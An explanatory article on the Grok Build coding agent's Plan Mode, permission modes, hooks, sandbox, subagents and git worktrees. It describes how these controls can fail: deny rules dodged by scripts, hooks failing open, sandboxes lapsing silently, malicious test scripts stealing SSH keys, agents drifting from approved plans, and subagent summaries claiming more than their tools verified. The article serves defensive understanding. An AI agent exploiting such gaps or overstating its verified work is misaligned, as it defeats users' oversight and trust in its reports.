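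xAI's product page told users in June that "every edit is blocked until you approve". That is accurate if "edit" means a call to an edit tool by the main agent. Most readers would probably take it to mean any change to their files, and in that sense it is wrong.

In the 28 June version of its documentation, preserved in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/modes-and-commands.md* (2026), xAI wrote that Plan Mode blocked "write tools" except for the plan file, but gave no rule for the shell, MCP tools or subagents. The page was also out of date in describing `/plan` as the command for viewing the plan. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.17* (2026), the 13 June version of Grok Build had already added `/view-plan` for that purpose and let users put a task description after `/plan`.

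On 12 July, version 0.2.98 made Plan Mode stricter. Edits to any file except plan.md now failed outright, even in always-approve mode. It is unclear what was looser before, because xAI had already described write tools as blocked in June. The release note emphasizes always-approve mode, so the most likely explanation is that this setting used to let some edits through. If so, the June documentation was wrong for users in that mode, who had no other check on the agent.

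The full list of exceptions appeared on 21 July in a new page about Plan Mode. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) logged the page in the early hours of 22 July, UTC, along with new pages on permissions, the sandbox and subagents. About two months after launch, Tech Jacks Solutions' question had a public answer, which was the one the article had warned about.

The central rule appears to have stayed the same through the autumn. Brethof AI confirmed in an October test that Plan Mode blocks edit tools, but reported nothing about shell commands or subagents. xAI repeated the rule in the 9 November documentation.

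### What approval commits the agent to

Approving the plan ends Plan Mode. The edit tools then work on every file, including files the plan doesn't mention, subject to the permission mode. In always-approve mode, the agent may finish without asking the user for consent again.

xAI's documentation describes no mechanism in the harness that compares the later edits with the plan. Technically, the plan is a text that the model has written and can read again. It guides the model much as the user's other instructions do, and the model can drift from it. Suppose the agent in the login example added the PKCE step after all. The edit would be an ordinary tool call, and nothing in the documented rules would stop it.

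The tests that the programmer asked for would probably not reveal this either, because they check whether the code works, and code with an unnecessary PKCE step can still work. They would probably also miss an agent carrying out the steps in the wrong order, as long as they pass after each step.

The closest thing to a check is an optional reviewer subagent, which xAI suggests Grok can start at the end of the walkthrough. It compares the finished diff with the original plan and flags any departures. This could well catch an extra PKCE step, but the review happens after the edits and relies on one model's judgement of another's work, and xAI hasn't said how often it misses something. Version 0.2.98 also included skills named "execute-plan" and "review", but the release note only explains where they store their files.

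Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out in May that a plan is only worth approving if the agent then follows it, and that none of the four coding tools it compared, including Grok Build, had published data on whether their agents do. Without such data, it is better to treat an approved plan as a statement of intent and check the result separately.

The diffs are the main way to do that. xAI promised at launch that after approval "every change shows up as a clean diff". For the login migration, the reviewer would see the session check removed from authMiddleware and a token check added in its place. Diffs also make unrelated changes easy to spot. If the agent had also altered the shop's pricing rules, the reviewer would see that file's name in the diff.

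Omissions are harder to spot. If the agent forgot the seven days of compatibility, the diff wouldn't show it. The best way to catch omissions is to reopen the plan with `/view-plan` and look for the code that fulfils each line. That takes a few minutes for a three-step plan and much longer for a thirty-step one, especially if several subagents have been editing at once.

The tool has become better at presenting changes. According to xAI's changelog, since version 1.0.51 a request to overwrite a file has shown the existing contents, so the user can see what would be lost. Since 1.0.53, an edit that touches several files shows how many others it changed, and diffs mark lines with plus and minus signs when colour is off. Version 1.0.75, dated 4 November, fixed a more serious problem in which rejecting one of the agent's changes could overwrite edits the user had saved to the same file in the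 meantime.

xAI doesn't say whether the diffs on screen include files that a shell command has changed. Git can compare the whole working folder with the last commit, however the changes came about, although a plain `git diff` leaves out new files that git isn't tracking yet. It makes sense to run that comparison before accepting a large piece of work, and xAI itself advises reviewing the full set of changes in an editor. Even that covers only files. If the agent had run a command that deleted the stored sessions from the shop's live database, every customer would have been logged out, and the diff would look the same.

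## What limits the agent outside Plan Mode?

Outside Plan Mode, permissions and a sandbox limit what Grok Build can do. Permissions determine whether a tool call may run, and the sandbox restricts which files and network connections an approved call can reach. The sandbox is off by default. xAI was still changing both in November. Its changelog up to version 1.0.92, dated 19 November, describes the tool before it moved to Cursor's harness.

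### The three permission modes

Ask mode, the default, gives the user the most control, but only if they read the approval requests. Someone who has approved forty harmless test runs in a morning may approve the next request without reading it.

In always-approve mode, only deny rules and hooks can stop a tool call. An older name for this setting, "yolo", still works in the settings file. In July, Ctrl+O turned always-approve on, but since version 1.0.82 the shortcut copies the agent's latest reply. A user with an older version who presses Ctrl+O to copy something could turn off permission requests instead.

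In auto mode, a classifier sorts tool calls by how dangerous they look and approves those it classifies as safe. xAI says dangerous calls "may still prompt" the user. Auto mode first appeared in the July documentation; the 28 June version, preserved by Tech Dev Notes (2026), described only Plan and always-approve. xAI doesn't explain how the classifier works, but it is probably a language model, since users have been able to read its explanation for blocking a shell command since version 1.0.74.

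Some shell commands skip the classifier, but since version 1.0.64 this happens only if every command in the line is on a list of allowed commands. The rule covers every command because one line can contain several. For example, `mkdir reports && rm -r orders` creates one folder and then deletes another.

The changelog also records that, until version 1.0.22, auto mode ran destructive forms of `git checkout --` without asking for approval. This command can discard changes that the user hasn't committed, and git usually can't recover them. A programmer who had corrected the delivery charge by hand could have lost the correction this way.

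When the classifier doesn't approve a call, an interactive session prompts the user. In headless mode, the call fails and the model receives the refusal, as Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.11* (2026) explains. Neither xAI's documentation nor its changelog reports how often the classifier approves dangerous calls or blocks safe ones. Without those figures, auto mode is hard to recommend for work the user couldn't undo.

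Grok Build takes the default mode from the user's or the organization's settings and ignores the project's settings file, so a downloaded repository can't use that file to turn on always-approve.

### How rules and hooks treat one command

Users can decide some cases in advance with permission rules. Each rule allows or denies a tool, and can include a pattern that the call must match. xAI's sample settings allow the agent to read files and run any command that starts with "git", but deny `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and everything in them. If an allow rule and a deny rule both match, the deny rule applies.

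Suppose the agent has committed the fix for the delivery charge and is about to run `git push`, which sends the commit to the team's shared repository. Deny rules and hooks can each stop the call in any mode, though xAI doesn't give the full order of the checks.

The sample settings contain no deny rule for pushing, so the call moves on to the hooks. A PreToolUse hook is a script that receives the details of a tool call before the call runs. xAI's *Hooks* (2026) specifies that the script exits with code 0 to allow the call or 2 to refuse it. A company could use such a hook to refuse any push to its main branch. Since version 1.0.13, a hook can also have Grok Build ask the user, and since 1.0.49 that question appears in every permission mode.

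If no hook blocks the push, the allow rule for "git" matches and Grok Build runs the push without asking the user for approval. Elsewhere, xAI treats `git push` as dangerous. If the user has only answered "always allow" to an earlier request, Grok Build still asks before a push. An explicit allow rule removes that protection, so anyone who copies xAI's sample lets the agent publish code without their approval. Allowing only `git status` and `git diff` would avoid this.

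These are the possible outcomes if no hook steps in, under the rules xAI published on 21 July:

| What applies to `git push` | Result |
|---|---|
| A deny rule | Refused in every mode |
| An explicit allow rule | Runs without a request |
| An earlier "always allow" answer, in ask mode | Grok Build asks again |
| No rule, ask mode | Grok Build asks |
| No rule, auto mode | The classifier decides |
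| No rule, always-approve mode | Runs without a request |

Deny rules block known mistakes without anyone having to watch the agent, but a rule for shell commands only blocks the commands its author anticipated. A rule against `rm -rf` wouldn't block a Python script that deletes the same folder. File rules had a similar gap with symlinks, which point to other files. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.14* (2026) reports that deny rules now check the file a symlink points to.

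Rules could also fail without the user noticing. Before version 1.0.50, one faulty entry could disable the other rules in its section. Until 1.0.75, Grok Build silently skipped rules it couldn't read, so a typo could leave the user relying on a deny rule that wasn't in effect. It now shows a warning when the session opens.

Hooks are more flexible because their authors can program any test. Since version 1.0.4, hooks can also rewrite a tool's input, and since 1.0.14 they can remove a password from a tool's output before the model receives it. But in July, if a hook crashed or exceeded its time limit (five seconds by default), the tool call went ahead. Since version 1.0.71, the author can block the call in that case by adding `"failClosed": true`, which any hook meant as a safeguard should have.

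Since version 1.0.64, only hooks managed by the organization run in an interactive session until the user trusts the project folder. This stops a stranger's repository from running its own scripts, but it also turns off the user's personal hooks. A hook that someone wrote to block dangerous commands won't run in an unfamiliar repository, where they may need it most, until they trust the folder.

### What a command preview can show

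Version 1.0.0 added full command previews, which make ask mode more useful because a user can't judge a script from its first few lines. The user still has to press Ctrl+F to expand long scripts, and long quoted arguments were cut off until version 1.0.38. Since version 1.0.22, requests to edit a file open with the diff expanded.

Until version 1.0.51, users could also give consent by accident, because typing or pressing Enter could answer a permission request. The plan review screen had similar shortcut bugs.

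Even a complete preview shows only the command itself. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines. If a malicious repository's script copies the user's SSH keys, the request looks the same as it would for a harmless script.

### The sandbox

A sandbox blocks some actions even when the user has approved the command in a permission request. If the test script tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system denies access. On Linux, Grok Build uses Landlock, a part of the kernel. Landlock lets any process restrict itself, even without administrator rights, to reduce the harm from bugs or malicious behavior (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2025). On macOS, Grok Build uses Apple's Seatbelt. xAI names no equivalent for Windows.

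The built-in profiles come from xAI's *Sandbox* (2026), with the stricter write limits that version 1.0.14 gave `strict`:

| Profile | Can read | Can write | Network access for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| `workspace` | Everything | Project folder, .grok folder, temporary files | Yes |
| `devbox` | Everything | Top-level folders except /data | Yes |
| `read-only` | Everything | .grok folder, temporary files | Blocked on Linux |
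| `strict` | Project folder, system files, .grok folder | Project folder, saved sessions, temporary files | Blocked on Linux |

"Everything" here means everything the user's account can reach. Under `strict` on Linux, the `git push` from the earlier example would fail even after the user had approved it, because git couldn't reach the network. According to the July documentation, the network block has no effect on macOS. This may have changed, since the notes for version 1.0.85 mention network-restricted profiles starting on a Mac.

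xAI suggests `workspace` for normal development. It keeps the agent from damaging files elsewhere on the machine, but the agent can still delete the project itself. It also does little against theft, because a malicious test script could read the user's SSH keys and send them out. A separate git worktree doesn't help with this either, since it separates files without restricting what a process can reach.

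To protect secrets, xAI recommends a custom profile with a deny list. Since version 0.2.66, of 25 June, the operating system has enforced these lists on Linux and macOS. A list might cover `**/.env`, a pattern for settings files that often contain passwords. The agent, its shell commands and its subagents then can't read, change or rename those files. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.66* (2026) notes that macOS checks the pattern each time a process opens a file, but on Linux Grok Build turns it into a list of files at launch. A .env file created later in the session would therefore be unprotected on Linux unless the user had listed its exact path.

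Custom profiles also fail more safely, because Grok Build refuses to start if it can't apply one. If a built-in profile fails, Grok Build warns the user and continues without protection, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 02d9359435d0* (2026), which describes the code of 27 July. Earlier versions may not have given even that warning, because according to the notes for version 1.0.90, profile failures are now reported "instead of failing silently". A user can get the same limits as `workspace`, with the safer response to failure, by creating a custom profile that extends it.

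The sandbox's network block doesn't apply to Grok Build's own connections to the model and its web tools, since Grok Build couldn't work with a cloud model otherwise. The block therefore probably wouldn't have stopped the July uploads, which came from the program itself.

### What an organization can fix centrally

Administrators can set limits in `/etc/grok/requirements.toml`. According to xAI on 10 August, these settings override both the user's own and any that the company sends remotely. For example, an organization can require a sandbox profile so that staff don't have to remember to turn one on.

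The same file can ban always-approve with the line `disable_bypass_permissions_mode = true`. The ban covers the command-line options, the keyboard shortcuts and the `/always-approve` command. It also blocks allow rules that match everything, which would have the same effect. Grok Build accepts the ban only from files owned by the administrator account, so an ordinary user can't remove it. The ban is much weaker on machines where developers have administrator rights, because they can edit the file.

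xAI doesn't say that the ban affects auto mode, so an organization that distrusts the classifier shouldn't assume it does. Nor does the ban stop broad rules such as the one for all git commands. To enforce checks of its own, an organization can install hooks that users can't switch off, and since version 1.0.36 it can also disable all other hooks.

Two further modes are mainly for automated work. `acceptEdits` approves file edits but asks before running shell commands. `dontAsk` refuses everything without an explicit allow rule, so it relies on a well-written list of rules rather than a user's attention or a classifier. xAI recommends `dontAsk` for automated jobs and combines it with the `strict` sandbox in one example. Another example on the same page, for reviewing a diff with an API key, uses `--always-approve` and no sandbox option.

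eWeek advises organizations to check that their policies still apply in headless runs and when many agents work at once. Version 1.0.92 made part of that easier: `grok inspect` now lists the hooks that a headless run would actually load.

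## How do subagents divide a task, and how many can run at once?

Grok Build's parent agent, the session the user types into, starts a subagent with a tool call, just as it starts a file search. It calls `spawn_subagent` with a description of the job. The subagent then runs its own agent loop and sends back a summary when it finishes. Subagents are on by default. Many articles say that up to eight can run at once, but that number seems to come from a leak about a different feature.

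### From one request to six searches

In xAI's launch demonstration of six subagents, the user asks Grok Build to find the cause of a "p99 latency regression". The p99 latency is the response time that 99% of requests stay within.

The parent agent first splits the search by assigning each subagent one part of the system, such as the pricing engine or the shared code libraries. xAI doesn't show the task descriptions. A useful description for the pricing engine would name the folder, the symptom, roughly when the slowdown began and what to report back, because the subagent starts with a fresh context that doesn't include the user's conversation with the parent.

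The six children then search at the same time. According to xAI's changelog, subagents have run in the background by default since version 0.2.85, so the parent can keep working while they search. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 393430ee4934* (2026) shows that by early August the harness also reminded the parent to keep working on the original task. When a child finishes, its result appears in the parent's conversation. Before version 1.0.22, the parent received only a pointer and had to make another tool call to read the result. Once the parent has all six summaries, it compares them and answers the user.

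The user can follow subagents as they work. The tasks pane groups them in their own section, and pressing Enter or Ctrl+F on one opens its full transcript, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.27* (2026).

The demonstration shows the interface, but it probably isn't a recording of a real search. The on-screen text describes a split into deploys, slow endpoints, database plans and cache hit rates, while the six subagents are named after parts of the code. Cache hit rates come from a running system, so an explorer that can only read and search files couldn't measure them. The counter at the end shows 54 seconds and 39.8k, presumably tokens, which is close to the 39.1k Grok Build uses to install a plugin in another demonstration on xAI's launch page. Either the counter leaves out what the six subagents used or the numbers are only illustrative. The page doesn't show the summaries or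 the cause of the slowdown.

### What the parent saves and what a summary can lose

Delegating work to subagents saves space in the parent's context window. Anthropic, whose subagents work on the same principle, explains that a child's intermediate tool calls and results stay in the child's context, and only its final message returns to the parent. If a child reads forty large files and reports back in one paragraph, only that paragraph enters the parent's context.

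The disadvantage is that each child has to choose what to include in its summary before anyone knows the answer. Suppose the pricing explorer finds that the shop now calls a shared library twice for each price instead of once, and the library explorer finds that this call now sometimes has to wait for another one to finish. Each change looks minor, so either child could leave it out of its summary, although together they might explain the slowdown. One agent with both files in its context would be more likely to connect them.

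A summary can also hide how thorough the search was. "Found no slow database queries" reads the same whether the subagent tested the queries or had no way to test them. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src be713136d2a6* (2026) reports that the standing instructions in version 1.0.1 tell agents and subagents to claim only what their tools verify. That may help, but it depends on the model complying, because the harness doesn't check the summary against the transcript. Willison (2026) found that subagents have their own instruction file in the published code, so users can at least read their instructions.

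If a subagent's summary leaves something out, the parent can usually recover it. Since version 1.0.22, a message to a finished subagent continues the same session instead of failing. Since version 0.2.56, the `resume_from` option also continues the subagent's original conversation in the same working folder. The user can reopen the transcript, which Grok Build keeps on disk. But the parent may not follow up if all six summaries are confidently worded.

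### Built-in types, custom types and personas

A subagent's type determines which tools it has. Grok Build has three built-in types, and accounts of two of them conflict. The table compares xAI's documentation of 21 July with the source code of 19 August, as described in Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src d92c5b0b8582* (2026).

| Type | Purpose | Tools, 21 July | Tools, 19 August |
|---|---|---|---|
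| `general-purpose` | Any task | Full capabilities | Unrestricted |
| `explore` | Reading and searching | No shell, no edits | Shell, but no edits |
| `plan` | Drafting an implementation plan | No shell, no edits | Shell, but no edits |

The difference matters in Plan Mode, where an explorer with a shell could change files despite the block on edits if the permission mode let its command run. The August account is newer and closer to the code, so it is safer to assume that these subagents have a shell. The `read-only` sandbox profile is more reliable than the block on edits for keeping a session from changing the project.

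The August code also removed `capability_mode`, an argument that let the parent set a child's capabilities when starting it. The child's type and that type's defaults now determine its capabilities, which makes them easier to predict. Since version 1.0.39, however, the parent no longer has to choose a type. If it doesn't, the child is presumably general-purpose, which xAI lists as the default, and so has the widest set of tools.

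Users can define their own subagent types in files under `.grok/agents/` for one project or `~/.grok/agents/` for all their projects. A team might create one for running tests and another for checking database changes. Since version 1.0.45, the parent can choose custom types directly, including those from plugins. A custom type can also override a built-in one, so an `explore` subagent in someone else's repository may not be the one xAI describes. For that reason, it's worth checking the repository's `.grok/agents/` folder before starting work there.

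Personas are easy to confuse with types. A persona changes only how a subagent behaves: its tone, focus and "contracts", which probably means what it has to deliver. A security persona, for example, could make an explorer pay more attention to unsafe input, but wouldn't give it new tools. xAI added a section on "Agents vs Personas" to the user guide, presumably to prevent this confusion, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.3* (2026). Users manage both with `/config-agents`.

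### What a subagent inherits from its parent

Subagents inherit their parent's permission mode, so if the parent is in always-approve mode, six general-purpose subagents can all run commands without asking the user. In ask mode, the user gets requests from all six and may be tempted to switch to a looser mode to keep up.

Before version 1.0.36, the harness rejected background subagents' shell commands that needed approval, without showing the user the request. A subagent assigned to run tests could have returned without running them. Grok Build now shows these requests, but until version 1.0.52 they could still disappear when the parent agent finished its turn.

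Subagents also receive some of the parent's tools, including web search and the search of posts on X. Subagents that come with a plugin have had access to the same MCP tools as the parent since version 0.2.112. Since version 1.0.7, subagents can't ask the user questions, so if a task description is ambiguous, they have to guess or report the problem to the parent. It helps to settle open questions in Plan Mode first, because subagents working on parts of a vague request can each interpret it differently.

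Since version 0.2.98, the parent agent has been able to choose a different model when it starts a subagent, such as a cheaper one for simple searches. Version 1.0.39 added a way to make all subagents use the parent's model. This is worth turning on for anyone who has switched models to keep code away from a particular company, because a subagent on a different model might send the code elsewhere.

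### Messages between subagents, and stopping them

In the simplest arrangement, subagents communicate only with their parent. If the pricing explorer finds that the slowdown began with a change to the shared library, the library explorer receives this information only if the parent passes it on.

Grok Build's subagents can also message each other directly, and the user sees these messages as rows naming the sender and the recipient. This could prevent the kind of loss described above, because the two explorers could compare findings before writing their summaries. But messages take up space in the recipient's context window, and a subagent that waits for a reply no longer works independently. xAI doesn't explain in the changelog which subagents can contact each other, or whether the parent sees the messages.

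The user can also send a subagent a message by refusing its request for permission and typing a reason. Since version 1.0.90, the subagent's reply appears in the main conversation.

Stopping subagents is more complicated than stopping a single agent because they may keep running after the request that started them has ended. Since version 0.2.117, the stop command has ended all background subagents, including those from earlier turns. Since version 1.0.4, a stop command given while viewing one subagent has ended only that subagent; before that, it stopped the main session. Users can choose in the settings file whether cancelling a request always stops its subagents or always lets them finish.

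### An illustrative calculation of time and tokens

How long a parallel search takes depends mainly on its slowest child:

total time = splitting + slowest child + combining

In an invented example, the parent spends 10 seconds splitting the latency search, the six explorers take 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 90 seconds, and the parent spends 20 seconds combining their summaries. The search takes 10 + 90 + 20 = 120 seconds. One agent doing the same six searches in turn would need 240 seconds, so six explorers are only twice as fast as one. A seventh explorer would help only if it took over part of the 90-second search.

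Each subagent adds to the total number of tokens sent to the model. Suppose a subagent makes five requests to complete a search. The first contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each later request adds 4,000 tokens of search results. Because the harness sends the whole conversation every time, one subagent sends 10,000 + 14,000 + 18,000 + 22,000 + 26,000 = 90,000 tokens, and six send 540,000. The parent agent also sends 10,000 tokens to split the task and 14,000 to combine the summaries.

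A single agent that searches one area after another starts with the same 10,000 tokens, but it keeps all its earlier results in its context. It can also stop as soon as it finds the cause.

| Approach | Tokens sent to the model |
|---|---|
| Six explorers and their parent | 564,000 |
| One agent, cause in the first area | 90,000 |
| One agent, cause in the second area | 280,000 |
| One agent, cause in the third area | 570,000 |
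| One agent, cause in the sixth area | 2,040,000 |

In this example, the explorers use more tokens if the cause turns up early and fewer if it turns up late. If a programmer already suspects the pricing engine, sending one agent there first makes more sense.

The comparison also depends on what the provider charges for repeated text. xAI uses prompt caching to reduce these charges, and most of the single agent's 2,040,000 tokens are repeats. If repeats within a conversation were free, a user would pay for only 126,000 tokens to have the single agent search all six areas, against 170,000 for the explorers and their parent. But the single agent's context window would contain 126,000 tokens by the end of the search, while the parent's would contain only 14,000.

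The calculation assumes that the six searches don't overlap. If every explorer has to read the same shared library, the user pays for that six times. According to a lecture on parallel subagents at UT Austin, a bad split "multiplies token cost and merge conflicts", and a task is ready to hand over when one can name its output and the point where it will rejoin the rest. The six searches pass this test, since each produces a summary for the parent to compare. Six subagents editing the same login code might not, even if git worktrees kept their files apart.

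### Where the figure of eight comes from

The earliest source for the eight-agent figure appears to be TestingCatalog's *xAI tests Arena Mode with Parallel Agents for Grok Build* (2026), published on 15 February, three months before the launch. It described an unreleased remote version of Grok Build that xAI was developing alongside the terminal tool. In a panel called Parallel Agents, the user could send one prompt to two models, Grok Code 1 Fast and Grok 4 Fast, with up to four agents on each, and compare the answers side by side. The code also contained traces of an "arena mode", which might score and rank the answers automatically.

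In the subagent system that xAI launched in May, the parent agent gives each subagent a different part of the job and combines the results, so there are no competing answers to rank.

Articles soon presented the leaked details as features of a finished product. On 17 February, The Bitcoin Street Journal's *xAI enhances Grok with parallel agents and arena mode* (2026) reported that xAI "has introduced" parallel agents and Arena Mode, though it added that both were still in testing. Two days after the May launch, Vaughan's *Grok Build Enters the Ring* (2026) described a terminal tool with up to eight subagents, whose work Arena Mode ranked before the developer saw it. On the same day, Digital Applied's *xAI Grok Build CLI* (2026) said that each of the eight had its own git worktree. A June post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, repeated the split of four agents on each of the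 two models.

None of this matches what xAI published. The launch announcement gives no maximum, doesn't mention Arena Mode, and demonstrates six subagents. The July documentation gives no number either, and the changelog from version 0.1.209 to 1.0.92 doesn't mention a limit of eight. Someone at xAI may have mentioned the figure elsewhere, but the leak is a much more likely source because so many articles pair the figure with Arena Mode.

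Some of the articles that repeat the figure are unreliable in other ways. *xai enters the coding agent race with grok build*, on the news site DevOps.com, also claims that the tool sends no source code to xAI's servers, which cereblab's tests later disproved. Basenor's *xAI Launches Grok Build* still made both claims in August, a month after those tests.

### The limits in later versions

xAI's changelog first mentions a general limit on subagents in August, in version 1.0.1. Before that, a parent that started too many at once could use up its file descriptors, the numbered handles that an operating system gives a program for its open files and connections. Grok Build now limits how many subagents it starts and puts the rest in a queue. The changelog doesn't give the number.

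Workflows are saved scripts that run a bounded set of subagents in the background. In the source code of 6 August, Tech Dev Notes found a default limit of 32 subagents running at once in each workflow run. If a script requests 40 subagents, 32 start immediately and eight wait. If each takes a minute, the job takes about two minutes instead of one.

Several settings control the number of subagents, and they count different things:

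| What the setting limits | Setting | Known value |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents running at once | `GROK_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS` | No published default |
| Children running at once in a workflow run | `GROK_WORKFLOW_MAX_CONCURRENT_AGENTS` | 32 by default |
| Levels of subagents below one another | `GROK_SUBAGENTS_MAX_DEPTH` | No published default |
| Total agents over a whole workflow run | `--agent-budget` | 128 by default and at most 1,024, according to Basenor |

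The figure of 32 comes from Tech Dev Notes' reading of the code and isn't in the official changelog. The evidence for the last row is weaker. xAI confirms that the budget setting exists, but the two numbers come from Basenor's *Grok Build Workflows, Explained in 5 Points*. Both are totals for a run, so a budget of 128 still allows at most 32 agents to work at once.

The depth setting that Tech Dev Notes found in the 27 July code matters because subagents may be able to start their own subagents. If each of six subagents started six more, there would be 42 in all. Another setting, `GROK_SUBAGENT_LIMIT_BEHAVIOR`, probably controls whether subagents over the limit wait or fail, judging by its name.

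Users can also set limits in the settings file. Before version 1.0.41, Grok Build turned subagents off entirely if the file's section on subagents contained only limits or model choices.

Users sometimes ran into other limits first. Until version 1.0.8, starting several subagents at once could freeze the parent session. Subagents started together could also send requests faster than the model's provider allowed, a problem fixed in version 1.0.9.

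All these limits belong to the original harness, and it is not clear whether the default of 32 still applies under Cursor's.

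## How do git worktrees keep parallel agents apart?

Subagents that only read files can safely share a folder, but subagents that edit can overwrite each other's work. Suppose two agents are changing the file that contains the shop's authMiddleware. The first reads the file, and while it works out its change, the second saves an edit. The first then writes a complete new version based on what it read earlier, which erases the second agent's edit. Neither agent sees an error. Augment Code, which makes AI coding tools, warns that nobody detects such overwrites until the code fails to compile or run.

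Sharing a folder also makes tests unreliable. If one agent has renamed a function but hasn't yet updated the code that calls it, the other agent's tests fail for a reason unrelated to its own task. It may then spend several steps repairing code that the first agent was about to fix. Commits get mixed up too, because an agent that runs `git add --all` stages the other's half-finished edits along with its own.

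Since version 1.0.44, Grok Build has run parallel tool calls one at a time when they edit the same file. This prevents simultaneous edits, but the second edit can still be based on an outdated version of the file, and the change doesn't make tests more reliable.

### What a worktree shares with the main checkout

A git worktree gives each agent its own folder. Git's manual gives the example of a programmer who is in the middle of a messy restructuring when their boss demands an urgent fix. The programmer creates a second folder for the same repository, makes the fix there, deletes the folder and returns to the restructuring, which is unchanged.

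If the shop's code is in `~/shop`, the project's whole history is in a hidden folder, `~/shop/.git`. Running `git worktree add ../hotfix` from `~/shop` creates the folder `~/hotfix` with a full set of the project's files, on a new branch named "hotfix". The new folder uses the history in `~/shop/.git` instead of copying it. Its own `.git` is a small file that points to a private subfolder at `~/shop/.git/worktrees/hotfix`.

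That subfolder holds what has to differ between the two folders, including HEAD (git's pointer to the commit currently checked out) and the index (git's list of what the next commit will contain). Because each worktree has its own index, `git add --all` in one can't pick up another agent's edits.

The worktrees share almost everything else, including commits, branches, tags and, by default, the repository's configuration. According to Coder's *Worktree Runtime*, a commit made in one worktree is immediately visible in the others. A user can therefore merge an agent's work without first sending it through a server.

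Sharing a repository also has risks, because an agent that deletes a branch or changes the repository's configuration does so for every worktree. `git stash`, which sets uncommitted changes aside, keeps them on a list that all worktrees share, so an agent that runs `git stash pop` can end up with another agent's changes. Grok Build seems to have had this problem itself. Since version 1.0.73, its `--restore-code` option has found the right stash even if another worktree has changed the list.

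By default, git won't check out the same branch in two worktrees. Each new worktree therefore needs its own branch or a detached HEAD, which points directly to a commit. The manual suggests a detached HEAD for throwaway experiments, and Grok Build uses one for its worktrees.

Worktrees are a poor fit for projects with submodules, which are repositories nested inside another repository. Git's manual describes worktree support for submodules as incomplete and recommends against multiple checkouts of such projects. Until version 1.0.50, Grok Build worktrees that started from a chosen branch could have the wrong submodule contents.

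### Starting Grok Build in a worktree

The command `grok -w` creates a worktree and opens a session in it. xAI's *Worktrees* (2026), last updated on 21 July, gives the location as `~/.grok/worktrees/<repo>/<name>`, so worktrees for the shop would be in `~/.grok/worktrees/shop/`. The project has to be a git repository. These are the main ways to start, under the original harness:

| Command | What it does |
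|---|---|
| `grok -w` | Opens a session in a new worktree |
| `grok --worktree=feat "refactor module X"` | Does the same, with a chosen name and a first prompt |
| `grok -w --ref main "fix the flaky test"` | Starts from a clean copy of the branch "main" |
| `grok -w -r <session-id>` | Continues an earlier conversation in a new worktree |
| `/fork --worktree` | Copies the current conversation into a second session with its own worktree |
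| `grok worktree create` | Makes a worktree without opening a session (since 1.0.42) |

Without the equals sign in the second command, Grok Build could take the prompt as the worktree's name. The `--ref` option arrived on 24 June and also accepts a tag or a commit, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.65* (2026). Scripts have been able to use `--worktree` in headless mode since version 1.0.19. For a fork, xAI's *Sessions* also lists `--no-worktree`, which keeps both sessions in the same folder.

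Without `--ref`, the new worktree starts from the current HEAD and includes the user's uncommitted changes. Git's own command copies only committed files. xAI's choice is convenient because the agent has the same code as the user, but it can complicate the merge. If the user has a half-finished edit in pricing.py when the agent starts, and the agent commits everything in its worktree, the commit includes that edit. Git will then refuse to merge the agent's work, because the merge would overwrite the uncommitted edit in the main folder. Users can avoid this by committing their own work before starting any agents.

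Because the worktree's HEAD is detached, the agent's commits don't belong to any branch at first. xAI leaves it to the user to "land changes with ordinary git", which usually means creating a branch in the worktree and merging it. It's best to create the branch before deleting the worktree. Otherwise the commits may have no reference pointing to them, and git eventually deletes such commits.

Some of Grok Build's worktrees may be separate clones rather than true git worktrees. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.21* (2026) lists three ways of creating them: linked, standalone and git. A linked worktree shares the main repository's history. A standalone one is apparently a separate clone, since the changelog for version 0.2.70 uses the phrase "standalone worktree clone". Its commits would not appear in the main repository until the user fetched them. Users can check which kind they have by running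 `git worktree list` in the main folder, which shows linked worktrees but not separate clones.

Before version 1.0.54, shell commands in a session that the user had forked into a worktree could edit the original checkout, which the user would have believed was safe.

An agent that uses a full path can still write to another folder if its permissions and sandbox allow it. The `workspace` sandbox profile wouldn't stop an agent in one worktree from writing to another, because it allows writing anywhere in the .grok folder, which contains all the worktrees. Stricter profiles can rule out worktrees, and since version 1.0.64 Grok Build has refused to create one in that case.

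Since version 1.0.67, when a user answers "always allow" for a tool in the main checkout, that answer also applies in its worktrees, so the user doesn't have to approve the same tool for every agent. Users who want tighter control over agents they aren't watching can turn this off with `worktree_inherits_main_approvals = false`. "Never allow" answers apply in worktrees whichever setting is used.

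### When a subagent gets its own worktree

Two claims about Grok Build's worktrees do not match what xAI has published. Digital Applied and many others write that every subagent gets a worktree, and Noqta added in June that each worktree is on a separate branch.

Worktrees are optional for subagents. At launch, xAI wrote that "you can launch subagents in their own worktrees", and according to the July documentation, subagents "can also request worktree isolation" when the parent delegates parallel work. xAI doesn't explain when they make that request. Explorers that only read and search have little need for a worktree, but two general-purpose subagents editing the same code do need them. A user who wants each of those subagents to have its own worktree can ask for this in the prompt, then run `grok worktree list` to check that the worktrees exist.

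Noqta's claim about branches conflicts with xAI's statement that a worktree is "detached at its base commit". An agent or a user can create a branch there later, which may explain the confusion. A reader of Noqta's guide who looks for the agents' branches may find none and conclude that the work is lost, although it is still in the worktrees.

### Three agents and three merges

Suppose the shop stores prices in cents but calculates order totals in dollars. These are the relevant lines, without the imports:

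```python
# pricing.py
def total(items):
    return sum(item.cents for item in items) / 100

# delivery.py
def ships_free(items):
    return total(items) > 50

# receipt.py
def receipt(items):
    return f"{len(items)} items"
```

The programmer commits everything, opens three terminal windows in `~/shop` and starts one agent in each:

```bash
grok --worktree=delivery 'Ship orders of exactly $50 free'
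grok --worktree=receipt 'Print the order total on the receipt'
grok --worktree=cents 'Make total() return cents and update its callers'
```

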